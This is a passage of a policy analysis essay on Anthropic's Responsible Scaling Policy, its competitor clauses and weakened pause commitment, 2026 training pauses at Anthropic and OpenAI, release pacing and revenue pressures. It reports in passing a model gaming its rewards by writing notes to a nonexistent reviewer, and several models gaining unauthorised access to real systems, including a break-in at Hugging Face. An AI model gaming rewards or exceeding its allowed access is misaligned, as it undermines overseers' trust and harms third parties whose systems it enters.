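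For each danger threshold, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has one column for what the company plans to do whatever others do, and another for what it recommends to the whole industry. For AI that could help expert teams make new kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic on its own would apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and would warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to such a weapon. Its recommendation to the industry is much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not reliably get round a model's safeguards or steal the model. Under the old policy, Anthropic was committed to adequate safeguards at this level. Now it says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

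Anthropic's old policy started from the precautions it thought adequate, and allowed it to lower them if a rival was reckless. The new policy starts from the precautions Anthropic thinks it can achieve alone, and raises them if rivals match the higher standard or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The difference matters mainly because a lab usually knows little about its rivals' unreleased models and internal security. When Anthropic lacks that information, the lower standard now stays in force, whereas the old policy kept the higher one unless Anthropic had grounds for thinking that a rival was reckless.

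Anthropic took on new duties in exchange. It must publish a risk report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals. It will publicly grade itself against these goals, although it says they are not hard commitments. If a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the chief executive cannot approve the report alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and can appoint some of its directors, must also consent.

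Four smaller revisions followed, not all in the same direction. In April, Anthropic added a statement that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it, and later that month it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports. In May, it changed the threshold for new biological weapons from a model that could significantly help a capable team to one that could stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The new threshold requires a more capable model, but it also covers weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, while the old one required something far worse. The July revision, version 3.4, lets the company limit the fully unredacted risk report to as few as 200 employees, whereas all regular staff were previously entitled to see it.

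### When Anthropic must still wait

An appendix to the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains what remains of the commitment to delay. It sets out three situations, the first two of which use the term "highly capable" for a model that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What has to be true | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
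| Anthropic in the lead | It has built, or will imminently build, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment until it has one or no longer believes its lead is significant |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable frontier model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge, and delay until it can |
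| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better precaution, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, with no duty to delay |

In the first situation, Anthropic will use its lead for safety without falling behind. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves the same way. The main difference is that Anthropic promises to use its lead for safety, whereas a lab could also keep it.

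The second situation requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single careless lab is enough to prevent the duty from arising. Suppose all the leading labs adopted the same clause. If they were all already careful, the clause could help keep them that way, because each would have to stay careful. But it does little to make careless labs careful, because if all of them were careless, none would have to change first.

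Neither duty to delay covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards. Anthropic's founders thought a careful lab would matter most in such a race, which is also fairly likely. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix leaves out. Amodei goes further and writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise does not depend on rivals, but it includes no test that an outsider could apply.

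Anthropic also judges the evidence itself. It admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation applies. A lab that wanted to avoid a delay could usually say truthfully that it had no clear evidence about its competitors.

### Was the old promise binding?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version at Anthropic, defended it publicly on its release. He had long favoured "if-then" commitments, in which a company agrees in advance what it will do if its models become dangerous. But he thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work, and he preferred ambitious but achievable goals. He accepted that many people had taken the old policy for an irrevocable promise to stop even if rivals did not, and that Anthropic was partly to blame. He thought it had never been such a promise, because the company could always revise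 the policy and the text had allowed for rivals that did not follow similar rules.

Critics objected that Anthropic's own staff had described the policy as binding. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, published "RSPs are pauses done right", a defence of such policies. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission for the British government, Anthropic also called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. The first version of the policy described the ASL-3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints". Even the introduction to the 2026 rewrite supports the critics. It describes the previous policy as a commitment to adequate safeguards "without regard to" what other developers did, and leaves out the exception that Karnofsky relied on.

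Karnofsky is right about what the policy said. The first version included a procedure for changing it, and anyone who read the second version closely would have seen that rivals mattered. But a company that tells governments a commitment is its policy's most notable feature cannot expect them to discount that commitment because of an exception elsewhere in the text. People who joined Anthropic because of the pause commitment have a similar complaint.

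His practical argument is harder to dismiss. If Anthropic expected to break the promise when it became too burdensome, it was more honest to say so beforehand. Keeping the promise in the policy would also have tempted the company to conclude that its models fell just short of a threshold. Yet the promise had been fairly easy to keep until then. Anthropic reports that it implemented ASL-3 at "reasonable costs", and it restructured the policy before reaching the levels where it expected much higher costs. So the years when the promise was in force provide little evidence that the company would have made a large sacrifice to keep it.

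*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause. Its verdict on the rewrite is mixed, which seems fair. Outsiders now get regular reports on risk across all of Anthropic's public models, which they did not have before, and in some cases an independent reviewer must comment on them, but they have lost a rule that could have stopped the company whatever its rivals did. Better information can partly replace such a rule if somebody else has the power to act on it.

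### A separate document for the law

Anthropic meets its legal duties mainly through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from the RSP. Those duties come from California's SB 53, which has similar aims to New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI. Anthropic says the RSP may satisfy some legal requirements, but that it wants to keep the policy focused on the most severe dangers. It uses the compliance documents for duties that differ from the policy or go beyond it, and for terms that the law defines more precisely.

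Anthropic has ordinary reasons for this arrangement. Lawyers want a document that follows the wording of a statute, and the RSP uses "catastrophic risk" more loosely than SB 53 does. But the arrangement affects how binding Anthropic's promises are. California can fine a developer that breaks the framework it publishes under SB 53. If that framework is the compliance document, a promise that appears only in the RSP probably carries no such penalty, and the company's board can change it after consulting the Trust. Calvin's complaint about the compliance framework therefore matters, even though the RSP's risk reports cover some models used only inside the company, because that coverage is voluntary.

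Putting the strict commitments in the legal document would have made them much harder to abandon. It would also have given Anthropic a legal reason to write weaker ones, since companies are careful about what they promise when a regulator can enforce it.

### The threshold of November 2026

The first important test of the new policy came nine months after the rewrite. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and its filings with the US securities regulator had to describe the risks to investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions. In the filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own research until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what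 it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

There are two ways to meet that threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic does not think it is close to this. The second is an observed or expected doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one, so if models normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, they would improve 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled pace.

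The threshold is meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that those models posed little catastrophic risk. In a separate assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

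Version 2.2 had a roughly corresponding threshold, AI R&D-5, for a model able to cause "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of AI capabilities. The new threshold is instead based on the pace of progress across several models. If Anthropic had judged in November 2026 that its next model would reach AI R&D-5, it would have needed at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the model. It also expected to need a written case that identified the main dangers from a model with the wrong goals and explained how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. It had promised not to train or deploy such a model until the safeguards were in place.

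Anthropic probably did not have that level of security. In its current policy, it recommends that the industry protect against well-resourced attackers but does not promise to do so alone. Read literally, version 2.2 would therefore have required Anthropic to hold back its next model.

Anthropic could still have avoided the commitment by amending the policy, or by invoking the 2024 exception and arguing that a rival was about to pass the same threshold with weaker safeguards. That argument might well have succeeded, since several labs were close together at the frontier. Even so, Anthropic would have had to tell the public that it was lowering its safeguards and how dangerous it thought AI had become.

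The current version asks for the following at the threshold:

- research projects on unusually ambitious forms of security
- central records of all critical AI development work, which AI systems search for threats and suspicious behaviour
- systematic tests of Claude's tendencies, including attempts to fool the tests
- an internal team better at defeating Claude's safeguards than all the participants in the company's public bug bounty programmes together
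- published risk reports with at least one outside review

Anthropic had dealt with part of this list before the announcement. It had launched the security projects by April. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October it met the goal of outperforming the bug bounties, using an automated system that it tested on its safeguards against biological weapons. The projects are real work, and some may prove more useful than a rule that Anthropic would have found a way around. But nothing on the list requires the company to stop training or hold back a model.

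A delay could come only from the appendix on competitors, and it is unclear whether that appendix applies. Its first two situations require a highly capable *model* that has been built or is at least imminent. Anthropic's declaration was about its rate of progress, and a day earlier the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold. As Zinner points out, the filing does not identify the future models it refers to or give an expected date for them. Even if one is imminent, Anthropic would still need clear evidence that no rival will soon have an equivalent, or strong evidence that all such rivals are careful. Either would be hard to produce.

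Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The delay was voluntary; the policy would have allowed the company to proceed immediately.

The episode also gives some support to Karnofsky's side. Anthropic would have found it very hard to make a declaration that could have halted its main product, especially in the month of a share sale. The declaration it did make carried few penalties, and it came before the evidence was conclusive. Securities law gave the company a separate reason to be candid, so its candor can't be attributed entirely to the policy. Still, a threshold with mild consequences may work better as a warning than one with severe consequences, as long as someone outside the company is prepared to respond.

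### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

OpenAI added its own competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements in that area. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to show that they are.

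These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's second version, which covered rivals that were only about to pass a threshold and set no minimum safety level relative to theirs. The rule about staying ahead of the careless rival is particularly useful because two labs that both followed it could not take turns undercutting each other. Each would have to stop its reductions above the other's level. However, OpenAI would judge for itself whether the conditions were met, as Anthropic does.

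The February 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was vaguer. Google described some of its precautions as recommendations for the industry as a whole, because they would protect society only if all the relevant developers took them. It added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not specify how it would judge whether others had done enough, or commit to announcing that it was holding back from adopting the protocols.

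Suppose a rival releases a model that gives real help with biological weapons and has almost no safeguards. OpenAI's clause would let it weaken its own protections, though not to the rival's level. Google could decide not to adopt some of its protocols. Under its present policy, Anthropic would keep its ASL-3 protections regardless, so its commitment is the firmest of the three for dangers that current safeguards can handle. Its commitment is weaker for the dangers of more advanced models, because Anthropic is not bound to take the precautions it considers adequate while the careless rival is still competing.

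Google and Anthropic have become more alike in how their safety commitments depend on rivals. Google separated its own duties from its recommendations to the industry a year before Anthropic did. In 2023 Anthropic rejected the idea that other companies' behaviour could excuse its own, but it has since moved towards Google's position. There is no sign that it was copying Google. Both companies had noticed that precautions are expensive and do less good if others do not take them. They converged because Anthropic loosened its promises, at least in what it commits to for the most dangerous models.

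### Scoring the written frameworks

A single clause can give a misleading picture of a long document. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria were drawn from risk management in industries where accidents kill people, and they cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance, which includes who is responsible for decisions about risk and who checks them.

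Anthropic scored 49% on governance, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25% and Amazon 21%. The two companies founded over safety fears outscored the two that came to AI from other businesses, as one would expect if a founding concern with safety still mattered, but four companies are too few to settle the question. Anthropic and OpenAI also depend far more on frontier models than Microsoft and Amazon do, so they have had more reason to write detailed rules about those models.

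The overall scores were low, ranging from 8% to 35%. The researchers calculated that a company could reach 52% by combining the best practices already in the twelve frameworks. Almost none of the companies specified the capability level at which they would pause development. Anthropic's score was for version 2.2, before the rewrite. The new risk reports and outside reviews might raise its governance score today, but the loss of the unconditional pause rule would lower its score in other areas.

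The researchers also warned that a company's published framework may not match what it does. One lab may take precautions that its lawyers would rather not put in writing, while another may describe a careful process and rush through it before a launch. A high score shows that a company has written down more of what good risk management requires, which at least gives employees and regulators something specific to hold it to.

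## Release pace and decisions to wait

Anthropic's first notable release decision was to hold a model back. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay it published in March 2023, the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4, and explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

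Waiting may have cost Anthropic a lot of revenue. ChatGPT became one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history, and Claude might have taken some of that market if Anthropic had released it in mid-2022. But hardly anyone knew in 2022 how large the market would be, so it is less clear that Anthropic knowingly gave it up.

Other labs also delayed releases. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about seven months testing it. Google had kept its LaMDA chatbot from the public since 2021, partly because it feared that a chatbot that made things up would damage its reputation. Google was not founded over fears about AI, so a company could hold back a chatbot in 2022 without that motive. Anthropic differed mainly in its stated reason, that Claude was more advanced than what the public could already use.

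### The dispute over pushing the frontier

In the same essay, Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities. These statements of intent did not include a promise never to release the world's best model, and Anthropic argued that some safety research can only be done on the most capable models.

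That spring, however, Anthropic told investors that it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available, according to a fundraising document obtained by TechCrunch. The company also predicted that those with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. In a podcast interview that August, Amodei said that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration that followed ChatGPT, but had done a lot to stay at the frontier once that acceleration began.

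The stronger version of the promise comes from reported conversations. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, and by the company's own figures the largest version beat GPT-4 on most common tests. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, then recalled Amodei telling him that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Nobody has produced a written promise in those words. Critics who raised the matter with Anthropic employees say many of the employees denied there had been such a promise. They say these employees pointed to the RSP as the company's real commitment, including its pledge to pause, which Anthropic has since abandoned.

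Anthropic could argue that it kept even the reported promise, because Claude 3 did not advance the frontier "meaningfully". GPT-4 had been on sale for a year, and Claude 3 beat it by a modest margin. Anthropic's leaders probably gave some investors and colleagues the impression that it would stay slightly behind the frontier, but the public evidence is too thin to show that it broke a commitment.

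The change in practice is much easier to establish. In 2022 Anthropic held Claude back because the model was ahead of the public state of the art. In November 2026 Anthropic released a model that set a new record for general capability. Amodei acknowledges in his November essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and adds in a footnote that a race to the top still works to some extent for a lab that is behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes that footnote as a reason to doubt the strategy of staying ahead, since a leading lab pushes its rivals to go faster as well as to be more careful. He also thinks Anthropic's standard of care is far too low to justify speeding up the field.

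### Release dates since 2023

The table counts a release when a developer makes a new numbered generation generally available, and leaves out updates between generations. "Wait" means how long the developer is known to have held back a finished or nearly finished model.

| Developer | Model | General release | Months since previous generation | Known wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | March 2023 | – | roughly 10 months |
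| Anthropic | Claude 2 | July 2023 | 4 | not known |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 | March 2024 | 8 | not known |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | May 2025 | 15 | not known |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 13 | 9 weeks after a restricted release |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | – | about 7 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 29 | not known |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | by 11 September 2026 | about 13 | some delay in August, length not known |
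| Google | Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | – | 2 months for the largest version |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 | December 2024 | 12 | not known |
| Google | Gemini 3 | November 2025 | 11 | not known |
| Google | Gemini 4 | by mid-October 2026 | 11 or less | not known |

The latest gap between generations is about a year at all three companies, whereas in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic released a new generation every four to eight months and OpenAI was in the middle of a gap of more than two years.

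Version numbers are partly marketing, though. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models during the long wait for GPT-5, and they mattered more than many models that got a new version number. If we count every major release instead, Anthropic and OpenAI still kept a similar pace in 2025, with about five each, or roughly one every ten weeks.

These dates show that Anthropic, the lab with the most cautious founders, does not release less often than its rivals. This doesn't prove that it has become careless, because a lab can release often and still test thoroughly, and the companies' schedules depend on similar chips and on each other's launches.

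### How far ahead, and how fast

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, against 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point lead equaled roughly four months of progress. Less than a week later, Epoch reported that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied the record.

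The score compares only released models, but METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic's invitation. Its November estimate of a doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that METR's researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI. METR also thought that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report.

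An important weakness of the estimate is that readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Still, METR has no obvious reason to exaggerate, and its estimate was less flattering to Anthropic than the company's own report.

No outside group has published a comparable estimate for OpenAI or Google, so it's unknown whether Anthropic is speeding up more than they are. The estimate does imply that delays matter more, because at double the pace, a delay of the same length holds back twice as much progress, provided that it actually stops the work.

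### The Mythos delay

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

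The danger seems to have been real. In June, Epoch reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. This also gives some outside support to Amodei's claim that the company gave up a large part of its lead, since nine weeks is almost a third of seven months. The comparison is rough, because a lead in hacking isn't necessarily a lead in the work most customers pay for.

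Amodei dates the wait from February, which would make it about four months, but Anthropic spent some of that time finishing the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was still in training for at least part of February. The company noticed then that the model was gaming its rewards, for example by writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, so it threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier point.

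Anthropic was also not ready to protect such a model. In April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. It froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the tasks on which a model learns by trial and error) for roughly a month, and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Most of the reassigned teams had met their security targets by early summer, around the time Fable 5 came out. This work was expensive, and a more reckless company might have released the model anyway, but it suggests that Anthropic waited partly because its own defences weren't ready.

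Anyone could see that Mythos Preview was not on general sale, so outsiders could check this wait better than most later ones. They had to rely on Anthropic to know when the model was finished and how much money the company lost by delaying.

### The summer pauses

During an internal test in July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computers. Days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

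OpenAI was also preparing to release Astra, which it thought might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. On 18 August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had responded by stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold, and a significant number of other jobs were waiting for more secure systems.

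Four days earlier, Anthropic had publicly taken the opposite position, arguing that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic usually sounded more cautious than OpenAI.

On 31 August, however, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused too. After the incidents, it had stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and briefly halted its own hacking tests on unreleased models. Some environments were still off. Anthropic had probably begun this pause before it argued in public that it didn't need one. The two positions are strictly compatible, because the argument concerned whole models and the pause concerned particular training tasks. But readers in mid-August would have concluded that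 only OpenAI was slowing down. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) implies this by setting the disclosure beside the earlier argument.

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic had similar triggers and probably similar lengths. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, at the start of September, Anthropic was the second leading lab to reveal a pause, after OpenAI. Google and Meta had also reported incidents that summer, but had not revealed any pauses. This is one of the few visible differences between the two labs whose founders feared AI and the large companies that came to it from other businesses. The evidence is modest, because Google and Meta may have paused some work without saying so, and the breach at Hugging Face was unusually embarrassing for OpenAI.

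Neither lab published an estimate of how much time or money it lost by pausing. OpenAI said that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitored, which is a lasting expense. The pause did not delay its flagship, Astra, for long. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Astra was on the market by 11 September, and that demand was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan.

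Nobody outside either company could confirm that training had stopped. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and Anthropic arranged a review by METR, but the two groups were asked to study what the models had done. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the slowdowns were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more positive. She argued that pacing meant giving a lab enough time to reach a reasonable safety standard and didn't require a fixed delay.

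### OpenAI stops again

OpenAI paused again soon after resuming. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September one of the company's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. This pause was shorter than the one in August, but broader.

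In the same period OpenAI held back a finished product. Its head of safety systems said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" because the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due at the White House, so the timing could have helped the company politically. But persistence is much of what customers want from a model that works on its own, so OpenAI was withholding something it could have sold.

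The September pause changed how OpenAI works. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company's frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

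OpenAI announced this pause while it was happening, an improvement on August, but the end was less visible. In late October, about three weeks after OpenAI says the pause ended, Reuters reported that training had resumed.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He said the company first wanted to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). It would wait longer, he said, if progress by January was not good enough.

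According to Amodei, no incident prompted the delay, which distinguishes it from the summer's pauses. Labs usually stop after something has gone wrong, and stopping beforehand is closer to what Anthropic's founders said a careful company would do.

Anthropic announced other waits on the same day, and some news reports conflated them with the training delay. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, which delayed some launches. It had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei did not give the length of either wait.

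He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company first sold shares to the public, ABC News reported. One day's trading in a new stock is poor evidence, and shareholders may have been reacting to something else. But the price would not normally rise that much if investors expected Anthropic to lose its lead because of the delay.

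How much Anthropic gave up depends on what it would otherwise have been doing. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, one reader asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend its computing power on the later stages of training them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be risky because an employee might expose it. Neither point settles the matter, because outsiders can't see the training schedule and the threat of exposure deters an outright lie more than a flattering description of a normal gap.

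The independent evaluators that Anthropic promised in September now work inside the company. They come from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. They could check whether a pretraining run had started, but the public would benefit only if they were also free to report it.

### The fourteen-day wait

As a further experiment, Amodei announced that after Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement. Amodei would like a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

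The downside of waiting should be small at first and grow as AI does more of the research. Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier, so it could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Embedded evaluators could check the dates fairly easily, but whether a model had advanced the frontier would be a matter of judgement.

### Are the delays far too short?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, estimated how long these measures would delay AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives median delays to two milestones, an AI that fully automates AI research and one that can do nearly all white-collar work.

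| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait, from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay is much less effective. In Lifland's model, it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. Its staff and existing models can keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the next run will benefit from them. A waiting period, by contrast, slows the process by which each model speeds up work on the next, so its effect can build up over several generations.

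These figures come from one group's model, and Lifland stresses that the 60–90 day estimates are very uncertain. The difference between days and weeks is probably more reliable than the exact numbers. If he is right, Anthropic also gave up little of its lead, because the delay barely slowed its progress.

The six weeks could still be useful even if powerful AI arrives on almost the same date, because Amodei's main stated purpose was to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment before training. Lifland objects that six weeks is too short. He thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it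 could without losing.

Amodei still thinks that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Another reader of the LessWrong post argued that if things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic wins the race and a 60% chance if a rival does, Anthropic makes the world less safe by dropping out. The argument is valid, but it depends entirely on the gap between the two figures, and every lab's leaders are likely to believe that the outcome would be better if their own lab won. It also applies only to a lab that stops alone, since a slowdown that bound every lab would leave the order of the race unchanged. Lifland and Amodei both want such a slowdown, though they disagree by years about how long it should last.

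## Revenue accepted and revenue refused

A lab that delays a model can sell it a few weeks later, but a customer it turns away may go to a rival and stay there. Refused revenue is therefore one of the better measures of what a lab will give up. Anthropic has refused some revenue since 2025. It has also taken money and adopted practices that look much like its rivals', largely because frontier models are expensive to build.

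### From training runs to sales targets

A lab has to pay for a model before the model earns anything. Altman said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and Amodei estimated in 2024 that the models then in training cost about $1 billion each. A young company can't cover such bills from sales, so it raises money from investors, who expect it to grow enough to justify the price they paid. It also has to reserve chips and data centres years ahead, in amounts that make sense only if sales grow as planned. To reach those sales, it needs products that people will pay for now. If the products sell, the lab can raise more money and train a larger, more expensive model.

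Each step is reasonable given the one before it, but at the end the company has much the same sales targets as its rivals.

| Period | Main capital raised by Anthropic | Revenue | Computing deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | $124 million, then $580 million | close to none | small |
| 2023 | up to $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google | about $100 million a year by December | Amazon becomes its main cloud supplier |
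| 2024 | another $4 billion from Amazon | about $1 billion a year by December | closer work with Amazon on chips |
| 2025 | $3.5 billion in March, $13 billion in September, up to $15 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia in November | close to $10 billion a year by December | $30 billion with Microsoft, up to a million Google chips |
| 2026 | $30 billion in February, $65 billion in May, $81.3 billion from the share sale in November | $33.2 billion in the first nine months | about $895 billion in total |

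The 2026 figures come mostly from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) reports that revenue reached almost $17 billion in the third quarter, twelve times that of a year earlier. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power bought on short-term contracts, which costs far more than power reserved years ahead, and on $2 billion of charges for a donation-matching programme.

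A shortage like that pushes a company towards long contracts. By November, according to Rijo, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and some lasting two decades. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) examined seven contracts in the October filing worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of them by value, so it owes about $441 billion whether or not it uses the computers.

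These contracts make some kinds of caution more expensive than others. Anthropic could afford to stop training for a few months because it could use the same computers to serve its customers. If it had to withdraw its best models from sale for a year, it would lose the revenue but still have to pay the bills. Amodei said in a podcast interview in February 2026 that a company could go bankrupt if it buys computing power for growth that arrives even a year late.

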